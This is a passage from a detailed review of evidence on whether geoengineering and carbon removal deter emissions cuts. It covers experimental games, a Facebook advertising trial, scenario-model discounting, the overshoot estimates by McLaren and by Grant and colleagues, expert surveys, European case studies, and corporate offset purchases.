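A policymaker's distrust of citizens matters most when the fix is unlikely to work. Suppose that citizens prevent the disaster 80 percent of the time without help. If they carry on as before, adding a fix with a 30 percent chance of working raises the group's chance of safety to 86 percent. A policymaker who believes that using the fix would halve the citizens' success rate, to 40 percent, expects a chance of only 58 percent and therefore holds it back. If the fix has a 90 percent chance of working, the same policymaker expects a 94 percent chance of safety and uses it. If the policymaker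 is wrong about the citizens, holding back the weaker fix leaves the group with an 80 percent chance of safety instead of 86 percent.

The pattern of choices does not prove that distrust was the motive, since some policymakers may have thought a 10 percent chance too low to bother with. Their mistake also did limited harm, because they mostly withheld the fix when it was unlikely to help.

Andrews and colleagues then ran a second experiment to check whether knowing the possible odds had kept citizens from becoming overconfident. Half the citizens did not learn these odds, so they could imagine that the fix would almost certainly work. A separate control group played without a policymaker or any mention of geoengineering. Citizens gave about 50 tokens in every condition, and only slightly fewer where the instructions mentioned geoengineering.

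People who take part in real climate negotiations have similar expectations. *Understanding Public and Expert Perspectives on Solar Radiation Modification* (Cherry, Kallbekken and McEvoy, 2025) reports a survey completed by 622 delegates to two United Nations climate conferences. The delegates' most common reason for opposing aerosol injection was risk, at 81 percent, followed by crowding out, at 68 percent.

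These delegates may not be making the same mistake as the policymakers in the game. They may be thinking of governments and oil companies, and the way citizens behave in a game is weak evidence of how those would act. Real aerosol injection could also do harm, so refusing it might turn out well even if one of the reasons for refusing was mistaken.

### The Facebook trial

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran a field trial on Facebook. They paid for advertisements in the name of a large American environmental charity, and these appeared in the feeds of about 340,000 users in 2018 and 2019. The advertisements invited users to "like" the charity's page or sign up for its newsletter, and each user saw only one version.

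The first campaign compared pairs of messages. In one pair, one message asked whether clean technology could help address climate change and invited users to promote "sensible" policy, and the other asked the same about solar geoengineering. A second pair used the word "rational", and a third presented technology as a fix for rising temperatures. The harshest pair had a picture portraying Republican climate policy as the work of "madmen" and text accusing "Big Oil" of making excuses. One version of that text described solar geoengineering as the latest excuse.

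About 1.9 percent of the 171,607 users in this campaign liked the page. Within each of the four target audiences, mentioning solar geoengineering made no significant difference overall. But so few users liked the page that the result is imprecise despite the large sample. Among users interested in the environment, 2.20 percent responded to the "sensible" message about solar geoengineering and 2.37 percent to the one about clean technology. By a rough calculation from these figures, mentioning solar geoengineering could have done anything from lowering the rate of likes by about a quarter to raising it by about an eighth.

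The "madmen" messages produced the clearest exceptions. Among users interested in the environment, the version that blamed solar geoengineering as well as Big Oil had a like rate 0.61 percentage points higher among conservatives, and 0.74 points lower among liberals, than the version that blamed Big Oil alone. Merk and Wagner attribute both differences to the Big Oil-only version, which appealed to liberals and put conservatives off. The exceptions are therefore better evidence about partisan advertising than about moral hazard.

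The 2019 campaigns also covered carbon removal. Some advertisements warned users not to let removal or solar geoengineering distract them from cutting emissions and asked them to support the charity's work on emissions. Others presented the technology as a way to limit climate change without emissions cuts and asked for support in exploring it. The share of users who signed up for the newsletter was as follows:

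| Message | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Carbon removal is a distraction from emissions cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal can replace emissions cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Solar geoengineering is a distraction from emissions cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering can replace emissions cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

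Compared with the message about cutting emissions, every other message reduced sign-ups among liberals and moderates by between a third and well over half. Nearly all of these falls were statistically significant at the 5 percent level, while the smaller falls among conservatives could be due to chance. The phrase "little effect" in the paper's title does not describe this campaign well.

Moral hazard is still an unlikely explanation, because sign-ups fell about as much among users told that the technology was a distraction as among those told it would make emissions cuts unnecessary. Users may instead have found an unfamiliar technology less appealing, or been put off by the extra text, since the message about cutting emissions was the shortest. But when the same messages were used to seek likes instead of sign-ups, moderates liked the page more often after reading that solar geoengineering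 was a distraction (3.56 percent) than after reading the message about cutting emissions (2.55 percent).

### What a click reveals

The trial had a large advantage over surveys and games because users came across the messages in ordinary life, from a real charity, and had no reason to think researchers were studying their response. A like also carries a small social risk, because friends can see it. Signing up for a newsletter is private but takes more effort and brings regular emails.

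However, a user who likes an advertisement about solar geoengineering may be supporting the charity, the technology or climate action in general. Merk and Wagner themselves interpret clicks differently across campaigns. In the first campaign, they would have counted extra likes for "sensible" solar geoengineering as crowding out, because users would be choosing it over mitigation. In the newsletter campaign, they describe the lower number of sign-ups as crowding out, because fewer users engaged with climate action. The same response could therefore count for or against moral hazard, depending on what the researchers assume the user meant.

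The trial also compared each advertisement only with other climate advertisements, so it cannot show whether users became less willing to support mitigation than if they had seen none. Facebook's software chose which users saw which advertisement. Merk and Wagner limited the software's influence by targeting political and age groups separately, but within those groups the people who saw each version may still have differed. They also caution that responses on Facebook may not reflect changes in wider beliefs, and nobody tracked how users voted or what they bought.

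### What remains artificial

The games measure mitigation more directly than clicks do, but the sums are very small. A citizen in Andrews and colleagues' game could lose at most a dollar. Low stakes do not by themselves bias a comparison between groups with and without a fix, since both play for the same money. But people who give freely when little is at stake may not feel the temptation that a cheap fix offers a country facing a costly energy transition.

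Players also knew far more than any government does. They knew what each contribution would achieve, and in Cherry and colleagues' games they knew exactly how well the fix worked or how likely it was to fail. People who are told the correct odds can hardly overrate a fix, as critics fear they will. Only Andrews and colleagues' second experiment left citizens free to overrate it, and even there nobody tried to persuade them.

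Cherry and colleagues argue that moral hazard was more likely to appear in their 2022 game because a fix with certain results should be more tempting. That reasoning holds for the fix's benefits, but the harm from too much cooling was equally certain, which may have encouraged players to mitigate.

The games also leave out delay. Mitigation, deployment and damage all happen within minutes, and the same players bear the consequences. A government that postpones emissions cuts because it expects a fix may leave most of the consequences to its successors.

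Andrews and colleagues call moral hazard a "purely hypothetical problem", but their results support this only for people who, like the citizens in their games, all gain if the group prevents the disaster. They acknowledge that some scholars see climate policy mainly as a conflict between those who would gain from mitigation and those who would lose. No player in these games earned money from emissions, and none could lobby the policymaker or advertise the fix to the others.

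## Scenario models and the cost of removals that never arrive

In climate policy, unlike in the games, decades may pass between a skipped emissions cut and the removal that should make up for it. Many of the computer scenarios behind climate targets rely on slower cuts now and very large removals late in the century. Two studies have estimated the extra warming if the removals never arrived, and their main figures range from 0.2 to 1.4°C. The studies calculate what would happen if governments and companies counted on removal instead of cutting emissions, but they don't measure how far anyone has done so.

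### Why late removals look cheap

The scenarios come from integrated assessment models, but here the modeller fixes a target in advance rather than asking how much warming is worth preventing. The target is often a carbon budget, which is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit for a given rise in temperature. The software then calculates the cheapest way to supply the world's energy within that budget. If the budget applies only to the total by 2100, a tonne removed in 2070 counts the same as a tonne never emitted. The modelled world can therefore exceed the budget for a while, which modellers call overshoot, and remove the excess later.

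Modellers also discount future costs, so a dollar spent later counts for less than a dollar spent now. *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet and colleagues, 2019) reports that the detailed models use rates of around 5 to 6 percent a year, in line with market interest rates.

Suppose cutting one tonne of emissions in 2026 costs $100 and removing one tonne in 2070 will cost $300. The table shows the present value of that $300.

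| Discount rate | Value today of $300 spent in 2070 | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $194 | Cut now |
| 2% | $126 | Cut now |
| 3% | $82 | Remove in 2070 |
| 5% | $35 | Remove in 2070 |

At 5 percent, the removal would look cheaper than the cut if it cost less than about $850 a tonne. Edwards and colleagues report expected costs from less than $10 to more than $1,000 a tonne, so even a fairly expensive method could look cheaper than the cut.

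One justification for discounting is that invested money grows. At 5 percent interest, $35 invested today would grow to the $300 by 2070. But nothing in the scenario makes anyone set the $35 aside, so people in 2070 may have to pay the $300 without a fund to draw on. They will also have lived with the warming from that tonne until then, and Emmerling and colleagues note that scenarios with overshoot typically don't count such damage.

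To see how much the discount rate matters, Emmerling and colleagues ran one model 168 times, varying the rate, the carbon budget and the removal methods. With a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and two removal methods available, lowering the rate from 5 to 2 percent shrank the overshoot from 46 to 16 percent of the budget, leaving about 300 billion tonnes less to remove. The carbon price needed today rose from $21 to $55 a tonne, while the price in 2100 fell from $1,093 to $289.

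The lower rate delayed net zero from 2072 to 2079 because the earlier cuts left less to make up. An early net-zero date therefore does not guarantee fast cuts now.

A target that limits temperature only in 2100 permits overshoot before then, whereas one that applies in every year does not. Johansson, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets*, compared two models and found that the amount of net removal depended largely on how the modellers had represented the target. Much of the late removal in scenarios therefore results from choices that modellers could make differently.

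### An "unjust and high-stakes gamble"

Anderson and Peters (2016) made the best-known attack on this practice in *The trouble with negative emissions*, a year after the Paris Agreement set the goal of holding warming well below 2°C. They examined 76 scenarios with a likely chance of staying below 2°C. These left a budget of 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at a time when the world was emitting about 40 billion a year. In many of the scenarios, removals were about as large as the whole budget.

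Most of this removal came from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). The crops would typically cover one to two times the area of India, and the bioenergy could equal up to half the world's primary energy use. Only one large-scale demonstration plant existed in 2016, yet many scenarios had BECCS operating at large scale as early as 2030.

Anderson and Peters base their argument on two possible outcomes. If removal works as modelled, weaker cuts now will probably lead to only a small and temporary overshoot of the Paris goals. If it fails, nobody can go back and make the missing cuts, and temperatures could rise towards the 4°C that people feared before Paris. The harm would fall mostly on poor communities that have emitted little. Anderson and Peters therefore reject the comparison with insurance and call reliance on removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They support research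 and possibly deployment, but want governments to plan emissions cuts as if removal will not work at scale.

Anyone who follows that advice acts like the planner who ignored the fix in the earlier worked example, and spends more than necessary if removal succeeds. The argument for it is that relying on removal that never arrives would be much worse.

Anderson and Peters also observed that few policymakers knew how much removal the scenarios contained, partly because modellers usually reported only net emissions. This complicates the charge of moral hazard, since people can hardly cut emissions less because of a technology they haven't noticed. But it makes more plausible the danger that a minister could see a chart in which slow cuts still meet the 2°C target and accept it in good faith, without realising that the later part of the curve depends on an industry that does not exist.

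### How technological promises entered the models

McLaren and Markusson (2020) argue in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* that other technologies played this part before BECCS. They divide climate policy since about 1990 into five phases, each with its own kind of target and favoured technologies.

| Climate summits | Form of the target | Prominent promises |
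|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Percentage cuts by a set date | Efficiency, switching fuels, early CCS |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A concentration, often 450 parts per million | CCS on fossil fuel plants, early BECCS |
| Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | A cumulative carbon budget | BECCS |
| Paris, 2015 | A limit on temperature | BECCS, direct air capture and other removal |

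Carbon capture and storage (CCS) is an example of this process. Developers promised that it would cut emissions from fossil fuel power plants by up to 90 percent, and modellers included it in their scenarios because it allowed a slower and cheaper move away from coal. Few projects got beyond research facilities, but the promise that new plants would be "CCS-ready" made it easier to keep building fossil fuel plants.

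BECCS was the next promise, and modeling shaped it. At first it seemed largely unnecessary, or too expensive, for a target of 450 parts per million. As emissions kept rising, later removal, which had once made the target cheaper to meet, became almost the only way to meet it in the models, and BECCS was easier to model than other methods. McLaren and Markusson expect solar geoengineering to enter the models next if politicians keep asking for scenarios that meet 1.5 or 2°C as the carbon budget runs out.

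They argue that each promise helped politicians put off costly and unpopular measures, often without anyone intending the delay. The sequence of events fits this account, but a history cannot show what governments would have done without the promises. Cheap fossil fuel and opposition to higher energy bills might have slowed mitigation just as much. The history is also a poor guide to how often such promises fail, because it hardly mentions solar power, which Edwards and colleagues cite as a successful technology.

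### McLaren's estimate of the carbon at stake

In 2020 McLaren also tried to estimate how much mitigation deterrence could add to the carbon dioxide in the air by 2100, in a world aiming to limit warming to 1.5°C. The estimate separates three ways this could happen.

The first is substitution and failure, in which planned removals replace emissions cuts but then don't happen. McLaren took the amount of removal in published scenarios and assumed that 70 percent of it replaces cuts and that none of it happens. The 70 percent comes partly from studies that ran the same model with and without removal. Another method gave a range of 35 to 84 percent.

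The second is rebound, in which the removal industry causes new emissions. Companies may use captured carbon dioxide to force more oil out of old fields, and the extra oil typically releases more carbon than the field stores. Farmers may also clear forest to grow energy crops.

McLaren calls the third "imagined offsets", and it comes closest to moral hazard in the usual sense. Suppose volunteers plant trees that should absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits may each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes, although the trees can offset the emissions of at most one of them. Similarly, many companies could each reasonably expect to use cheap removal in future, although there will not be enough for all of them. To estimate this effect, McLaren assumed that every emissions cut costing more than $100 a tonne was at risk, because advocates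 often suggest that removal could cost less than that. The estimate excludes cuts already counted as replaced by removal.

McLaren worked in tonnes of carbon, and the table converts the results to carbon dioxide.

| Source of extra emissions by 2100 | Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 180–840 |
| Rebounds | 90–490 |
| Imagined offsets | 670–1,090 |
| Combined | 1,360–2,000 |

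The combined range is narrower than the sum of the rows because the third effect shrinks as the first grows. If a plan replaces many cuts with removal, fewer expensive cuts remain for people to abandon informally. Even the low end of the combined range equals about 30 years of current emissions.

This would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming under a mid-range estimate of how strongly the climate responds, and 0.9 to 1.4°C under an estimate at the top of the accepted range. McLaren's main results leave out the bottom of that range, where the added warming would be about 0.3 to 0.4°C.

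McLaren presents the total as a plausible worst case. It is high partly because McLaren assumes that all the large-scale removal fails and all the expensive cuts are at risk, and subtracts nothing for any benefit removal might have for mitigation. The first two effects are also hard to combine, since an industry that never appears cannot clear forests or supply oil fields. McLaren recognises this and imagines an industry that grows and then fails to keep the carbon out of the air.

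The imagined offsets are the weakest part of the estimate because they are based on a price threshold rather than on observations of what companies or governments did. They make up about four-fifths of the lower total and a third of the higher one.

### A decade that always expects removal in the next

In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, Grant and colleagues (2021) studied only effects they could represent in a single model. They used targets of 1.75 and 2°C because they needed scenarios with no carbon removal, and 1.5°C is very hard to reach without it. The table shows how far emissions fell by 2030 in the 1.75°C scenarios.

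| Discount rate | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 with removal available later | Without removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 billion tonnes | 10.7 billion tonnes |
| 3% | 24.2 billion tonnes | 11.4 billion tonnes |
| 5% | 28.6 billion tonnes | 12.1 billion tonnes |

Without removal, the discount rate made little difference because mitigation could not be postponed. Mitigation then cost about 3 percent of world output over the century, compared with 1 percent when removal was available, and the cost peaked at 5 to 6 percent in the mid-2030s. Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall twice as fast in case negative emissions fail* adds that the world would have needed 1,000 gigawatts of new renewable capacity a year by the mid-2020s, four times the rate in 2020.

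Grant and colleagues then made the success of removal uncertain until after 2030. With a 20 percent chance of failure and a 1.75°C target, the best plan cut emissions in 2030 to about 12 billion tonnes, almost as low as if removal were impossible. In the earlier worked example, the same chance of failure would raise mitigation only from 3 units to 3.4. The effect is larger here because the 1.75°C target is absolute. If removal fails after a decade of slow cuts, the target can no longer be met, so even a small risk of failure requires nearly the full effort. With the looser 2°C target, the risk of failure had less effect on the plan.

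In the scenario closest to critics' fears, planners repeatedly expect removal to arrive in the next decade and relax their emissions cuts, but it never does. In the 1.75°C case, the world exceeds its carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, and warming reaches about 0.3°C above the target. Across both targets, warming overshoots by 0.2 to 0.3°C.

In the opposite scenario, the world cuts emissions as if removal were impossible, then removes carbon as well when the technology succeeds. Removal takes another 825 billion tonnes out of the air, and warming in 2100 is about 1.2°C. The total discounted cost is 20 percent higher than in the scenario without removal.

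Real emissions have followed neither path. They are still above 40 billion tonnes a year and growing, so the 2030 figures are now more useful as a comparison than as a plan. The growth does not prove mitigation deterrence, because governments had many other reasons to miss these paths.

### Why the two estimates differ

McLaren's total is at least three times the excess of 400 billion tonnes that Grant and colleagues found, mostly because it includes more effects. Grant and colleagues modelled only formal substitution followed by failure. McLaren estimates that effect alone at 180 to 840 billion tonnes, a range that includes their figure. The rest of McLaren's total comes from rebounds and imagined offsets.

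*Beyond 'doing both'* (2026), a paper on how people write about carbon removal, merges the two findings. It cites both studies for the statement that mitigation deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of the 1.5°C limit by 0.3 to 1.5°C. McLaren's upper figure is 1.4°C, and Grant and colleagues measure their 0.2 to 0.3°C from targets of 1.75 and 2°C rather than the 1.5°C limit.

The words "could be causing" are a bigger problem than the rounding, because both studies assume that expected removal replaces emissions cuts, then calculate what follows if the removal fails. They show that deterrence would matter a great deal if it happened on this scale, but they don't test whether it is happening.

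### Planned and delivered removals

Evidence that planned carbon removal fails to arrive is easier to find than evidence that it replaces emissions cuts. Edwards and colleagues compare the removal in countries' pledges with the amount in the 1.5°C scenarios that have the most ambitious emissions cuts.

| Billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal in country pledges | 2.54 | 2.66 | 3.60 |
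| Removal in the scenarios | 2.85 | 3.91 | 8.75 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

This gap is between the removals governments have pledged and the larger amount in the scenarios. The world currently removes only 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Because governments have pledged less than the scenarios contain, the table is not evidence that they rely too much on removal. But anyone who cites these scenarios to show that 1.5°C is within reach is counting removals that no country has pledged. Only about a third of countries mention the newer methods in their mid-century strategies.

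Companies have announced much more, over 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050. Edwards and colleagues consider these announcements barely credible, and developers have recently built only a fifth of what they planned. Even if the newer methods keep growing by 40 percent a year, they will need another 18 years to go from 2 million tonnes a year to a billion. Few industries keep up such growth for so long, though it is not impossible.

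These figures support the "failure" half of McLaren's first mechanism, but not the "substitution" half.

### The case for keeping removal in the scenarios

Modellers can reply that a scenario shows what would be cheapest, or merely possible, under certain assumptions, and is not a forecast. Implausibly large removals in a scenario may even be a useful sign that the target is getting harder to reach. This is a fair defence of the models, but a weaker defence of how people use them, since a reader of the final chart may never see the assumptions.

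Critics and modellers agree that the world needs some carbon removal. Every scenario that Edwards and colleagues assessed as reaching net zero includes billions of tonnes of additional removal. Markusson and McLaren warn that relying on removal is likely to enable delay, but they also see little or no hope of meeting net zero targets without it. A reply to Anderson and Peters in *Science*, reproduced in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to "The trouble with negative emissions"*, objected that calling removal a gamble could sideline important options.

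Too much caution about carbon removal could cause the failure that critics predict. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Ambitious Co-scaling of Carbon Dioxide Removal and Decarbonization Delivers Better Climate Outcomes*, point out that plans that avoid large removals also discourage investment in the technology. If countries then miss their emissions targets, removal will not be ready. They model a path that expands removal and emissions cuts as fast as possible, and find that it does better for the climate than favouring either one. This is unsurprising, since the path includes more of both, and they describe it as an upper bound under ideal conditions. Critics doubt that governments would pursue both.

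There is also little removal to spare for offsetting avoidable emissions. *Preserving carbon dioxide removal to serve critical needs* (Shindell and Rogelj, 2025) examined 81 low-cost scenarios that overshoot 1.5°C and then return to it. In 78 of them, offsetting hard-to-avoid emissions and reversing the overshoot would use up all the removal the world can sustainably provide.

One remedy is to set separate targets for emissions and removals. The country in the earlier example could promise to emit no more than 5 million tonnes a year by 2050 and to remove at least 5 million. It could no longer meet its pledge by emitting 40 million and removing 40 million, and it would still have to cut emissions if the removals failed. Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, conclude that requiring both emission cuts and removals, separately and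 soon, could help prevent deterrence while the removal industry grows.

Economists usually prefer a single market, in which one carbon price determines how far emissions are cut and how much CO2 is removed. Setting separate targets for cuts and removals need not cost much in modelled paths to net zero, as the title of *Separating CO2 emission from removal targets comes with limited cost impacts* (2025) indicates.

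But a government that expects plentiful removal can still choose a weak emissions target, even if it sets a separate target for removal. Separate targets do let voters and courts see how much the country intends to go on emitting. They offer less protection against imagined offsets, which arise when companies delay cuts that no target requires them to make.

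## What experts, companies and governments have done

Scenario studies assume that expected removals replace emissions cuts. To test this, researchers have studied people whose decisions directly affect emissions. Specialists in solar geoengineering and carbon removal still put mitigation first. But European case studies show industries and officials using the promise of removal to defend existing production, and some companies buy cheap offsets when investors press them to look greener. It is much harder to establish that any of them would have cut emissions faster without the promise of removal.

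### The objection to opinion surveys

Some researchers consider the danger of deterrence overstated or unproven. In *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023) traced the disagreement largely to differences in what researchers study. Those who study individuals tend to define deterrence narrowly and leave out the economic and political setting in which companies and governments promise removal. Carton and colleagues think this limits the value of such work, and want studies of the interests and institutions that may drive delay.

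The objection is valid within limits, since a survey of voters would not detect the carbon removal that a ministry writes into its climate plan. But Carton and colleagues also want to broaden what counts as evidence. The drawback is that although an opinion experiment can produce evidence against deterrence, as most have, it is less clear what a case study would have to find to count against it.

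Markusson and colleagues take up this programme in their introduction to a 2024 collection of case studies. They regard deterrence as a structural phenomenon that is hard to isolate as a single piece of evidence. All the cases are European. The collection is also not an independent check on the 2023 review, because all four people who wrote the review co-wrote the introduction, and one of them, Hougaard, contributed the Danish case.

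### How promised removals enter decisions

Markusson and colleagues describe three processes by which carbon removal can deter emissions cuts: people imagine it in ways that suit existing industries, measure it in ways that make it easier to rely on, and use it to offset emissions they could avoid.

Hougaard found that many different organisations in Denmark promoted biochar, a form of carbon removal, as a climate solution, and that it came to play a surprisingly large part in Danish climate policy. This made it easier to continue livestock-heavy industrial farming. Producers would have to expand biochar output drastically to meet the government's plans, and its effects are still uncertain. If it falls short, farm emissions will be higher than planned.

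The Danish case would be stronger evidence of deterrence if ministers had drafted tighter limits on livestock and dropped them once biochar became an option. Denmark has since agreed to start taxing farmers on their animals' emissions in 2030, so the promise of biochar did not block every new measure.

Palm and colleagues studied how petrochemical companies describe a future of "circular carbon", in which machines capture carbon dioxide from the air and factories turn it into plastic, replacing oil as the raw material. Carbon used this way returns to the air when the plastic burns, so it is not durably removed, but the industry blurs the difference between using carbon and removing it, and says little about making less plastic. The companies can therefore describe a low-carbon future without planning to reduce their reliance on oil in the meantime.

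In 2023 Vicki Hollub, then chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, told an energy conference that direct air capture would give the industry a licence to keep operating for another 60 to 80 years. Her statement is clear evidence of how one company hoped to use carbon removal, but weaker evidence that removal changed the company's plans, because oil companies without capture technology also plan to keep producing oil.

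Better measurement can also deter emissions cuts. In Stanley's study of forest carbon, more accurate methods allowed the same trees to generate more carbon credits. Suppose a forest absorbs 1,000 tonnes a year, but uncertainty limits the owner to selling credits for 700. If new instruments raise that limit to 900, buyers can justify another 200 tonnes of emissions, although the trees absorb no more than before.

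In Britain, a lack of measurement standards has so far prevented a large market in biochar credits. Price and colleagues still see a danger, because people who expect cheap credits later may do less to cut emissions now. Between them, the two studies argue that deterrence can arise both when measurement is good and when it is missing. Both explanations are plausible, but if the theory fits either case, only evidence about actual emissions can test it.

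The European Union's "carbon farming" policy, which encourages farmers and foresters to store carbon in soils and trees, illustrates offsetting. Brad and Schneider found that agribusiness and the biomass industry did most of the lobbying. The EU's proposed certification scheme would let buyers use removal credits to offset emissions they could have avoided. Another rule lets governments count removals by land and forests against emissions from sectors such as transport. This is the most concrete of the cases because the accounting rules explicitly allow removals to substitute for emissions cuts, but it does not show how many tonnes of transport emissions would otherwise have been cut.

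Markusson and colleagues add that companies can pay to spread their promises, and that journalists often lack the time to check them. But a review by Bellamy and colleagues found that most newspaper articles on carbon removal stressed the need to cut emissions. Both could be true if companies reach investors and officials through channels other than newspapers.

### What specialists would fund

People who work on a technology may come to overrate it, and governments rely on them for advice. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018), in *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, therefore surveyed researchers in April 2015. They invited 883 people who worked on climate change or geoengineering and analysed the answers of 253. Participants divided the budget of an imagined global climate strategy up to 2030 among mitigation, adaptation, carbon removal and radiation management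 (mainly solar geoengineering).

On average, participants gave 54 percent of their budgets to mitigation, 28 percent to adaptation, 12 percent to carbon removal and 5 percent to radiation management. Of all participants, 41 percent gave nothing to radiation management, as did 28 percent of the specialists in it. The table shows how specialists' budgets differed from those of other researchers. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

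| Specialists in | Extra share for their own field | Difference in the share for mitigation | Plausible range for mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation management | +1.3 points | +3.2 points | −2.1 to +8.5 |
| Carbon removal | +2.8 points | −3.6 points | −9.8 to +2.5 |
| Adaptation | +13.2 points | −11.2 points | −17.4 to −5.0 |

Merk and colleagues conclude that neither radiation nor removal specialists display moral hazard. The data support this fairly well for radiation specialists, since the best estimate is that they gave mitigation more money. The support is weaker for removal specialists, because a cut of up to ten points in mitigation's share remains possible. Only adaptation specialists clearly gave mitigation a smaller share, and few people now regard adaptation as a threat to mitigation. Favouring one's own field may therefore describe these answers better than moral hazard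 does.

The radiation specialists seemed aware of the dangers of their subject. Among them, 64 percent thought the risks of stratospheric aerosol injection were very large, compared with 57 percent of the other researchers. More of the specialists also expected very large benefits (27 percent, compared with 8 percent of the others). Among all participants, 85 percent opposed global field research.

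The survey has several weaknesses as a test of deterrence. Participants divided a budget of unspecified size, so someone who gave mitigation the usual share might still have wanted to spend less on it in total. Just over half worked at German institutions, where debate about geoengineering tends to be more critical than elsewhere. The survey also counted carbon capture and storage as mitigation, so it could not detect a preference for capturing emissions over phasing out fossil fuels. Finally, researchers choose their specialities, and those who care most about mitigation may have taken up solar geoengineering out of alarm at slow progress. Comparing them with their colleagues would then reveal little about how the work affected their priorities.

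### What removal researchers expect of everyone else

In *Consensus on Carbon Dioxide Removal*, Howard and Sylvan (2024) surveyed 699 researchers who had published on removal in leading journals. In one question, Howard and Sylvan asked what would happen to other efforts to limit emissions if no large-scale removal method became viable by 2075. Of the 463 who answered it, 48 percent expected significantly more mitigation, 38 percent expected about the same amount, and 14 percent expected significantly less.

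The trade outlet E&E News (Hiar 2024, *Carbon removal experts*) presented the survey as a warning that carbon removal could weaken mitigation. Howard and Sylvan write more cautiously that the prospect of removal may be a moral hazard, or that removal may be a cheaper route that makes some less desirable cuts unnecessary. The survey question cannot distinguish between these explanations, because even the perfectly informed planner in the earlier worked example mitigates more when there is no fix. The responses show that about half of these researchers see removal as a substitute for some mitigation. That is a condition for deterrence, but it does not show that anyone has misjudged the odds.

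The survey's median forecast was that the world would remove 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2075. The same pool of researchers gave a median of about 25 billion tonnes for the removal a net zero world would need that year. More than 95 percent of those who answered both questions gave figures implying that the world would miss net zero in 2075. If governments plan for the larger amount and these forecasts are right, removals will fall far short of plans. Respondents also expected, on average, that 19 percent of captured carbon dioxide would go into oil fields to bring up more crude.

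The 14 percent of respondents who expected less mitigation without removal also had a plausible view. Howard and Sylvan suggest that climate goals might then look unachievable, and people might give up.

### Companies that buy offsets

Companies can already buy carbon credits cheaply and claim progress without cutting their own emissions. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody else has removed or avoided emitting, and a company that "retires" the credit can count that tonne against its own emissions. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary credits, many of them from renewable energy or forest protection, so it is only indirect evidence about carbon removal. But the temptation is similar, because in both cases a company can rely on a tonne dealt with elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions.

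*Correlation or Causation?* (Lauer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several industry studies that found that companies that buy carbon credits cut their emissions faster than companies that don't. Sylvera, which rates carbon credits, compared 102 large companies and found that buyers cut their emissions by 6.2 percent a year and the others by 3.4 percent. The data company MSCI found median cuts of 3.6 percent a year among substantial users of credits and 1.5 percent among non-users.

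These comparisons have a serious selection problem, because companies choose whether to buy credits. A company with green customers, a climate target and a large environmental staff is more likely to buy credits and also more likely to cut its emissions. Suppose that, without credits, 100 eager companies would cut emissions by 6 percent a year and 100 reluctant ones would cut them by 2 percent. Most of the eager companies buy credits and most of the reluctant ones do not. Suppose also that buying credits reduces any company's annual cut by one percentage point.

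| | Buy credits | Do not buy credits |
|---|---|---|
| Eager companies | 80, cutting 5% a year | 20, cutting 6% a year |
| Reluctant companies | 20, cutting 1% a year | 80, cutting 2% a year |
| Average cut | 4.2% a year | 2.8% a year |

The companies that bought credits appear to do much better, even though credits slowed each buyer's own emissions cuts. The same problem could also hide a benefit of credits if companies bought them mainly because their own emissions were unusually hard to cut.

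The data are also poor. Companies report their own figures, and in one check more than a third of the known buyers had not disclosed their purchases, so some were probably counted as "non-buyers". MSCI found no significant difference between users and non-users in energy or utilities, where emissions are high. Cabello points out in *Offsets discredited* that another industry study, by Ecosystem Marketplace, attributed more than 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2021 to a Turkish glassmaker. The company later put its emissions for a year at 11.7 million tonnes.

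Most of the people in this dispute have a stake in it. Sylvera and MSCI sell services to the carbon market. Cabello's organisation, SOMO, wants to abolish offsetting, and the campaign group Carbon Market Watch paid for the review by Lauer and colleagues. Carbon Market Watch's *The weak link* concludes that it is practically impossible to determine whether credits change a company's own efforts to cut emissions. That undermines both the industry's claim that credits speed up emissions cuts and any confident claim that they slow them down.

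### Small sums and cheap credits

Stolz and Probst (2025), in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies*, studied 89 large oil and gas companies, airlines and carmakers, which together retired about a quarter of all voluntary carbon credits in 2022. After allowing for revenue, sector and region, they found no significant link between the number of credits a company retired and either the change in its direct emissions over about five years or the ambition of its climate targets.

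The emissions analysis covered 78 companies, few enough that it could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The researchers also excluded Inpex, a Japanese oil and gas company whose direct emissions had grown almost twelvefold. They report that it was the only company that would have changed the result substantially. Excluding such an extreme case is reasonable, but Inpex was one of the companies that planned to use credits to meet their targets.

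Stolz and Probst explain the lack of a link partly by how little companies spend on credits. The five largest buyers' spending averaged about 1 percent of what they invested in their businesses, so moving that money into emissions cuts would achieve little.

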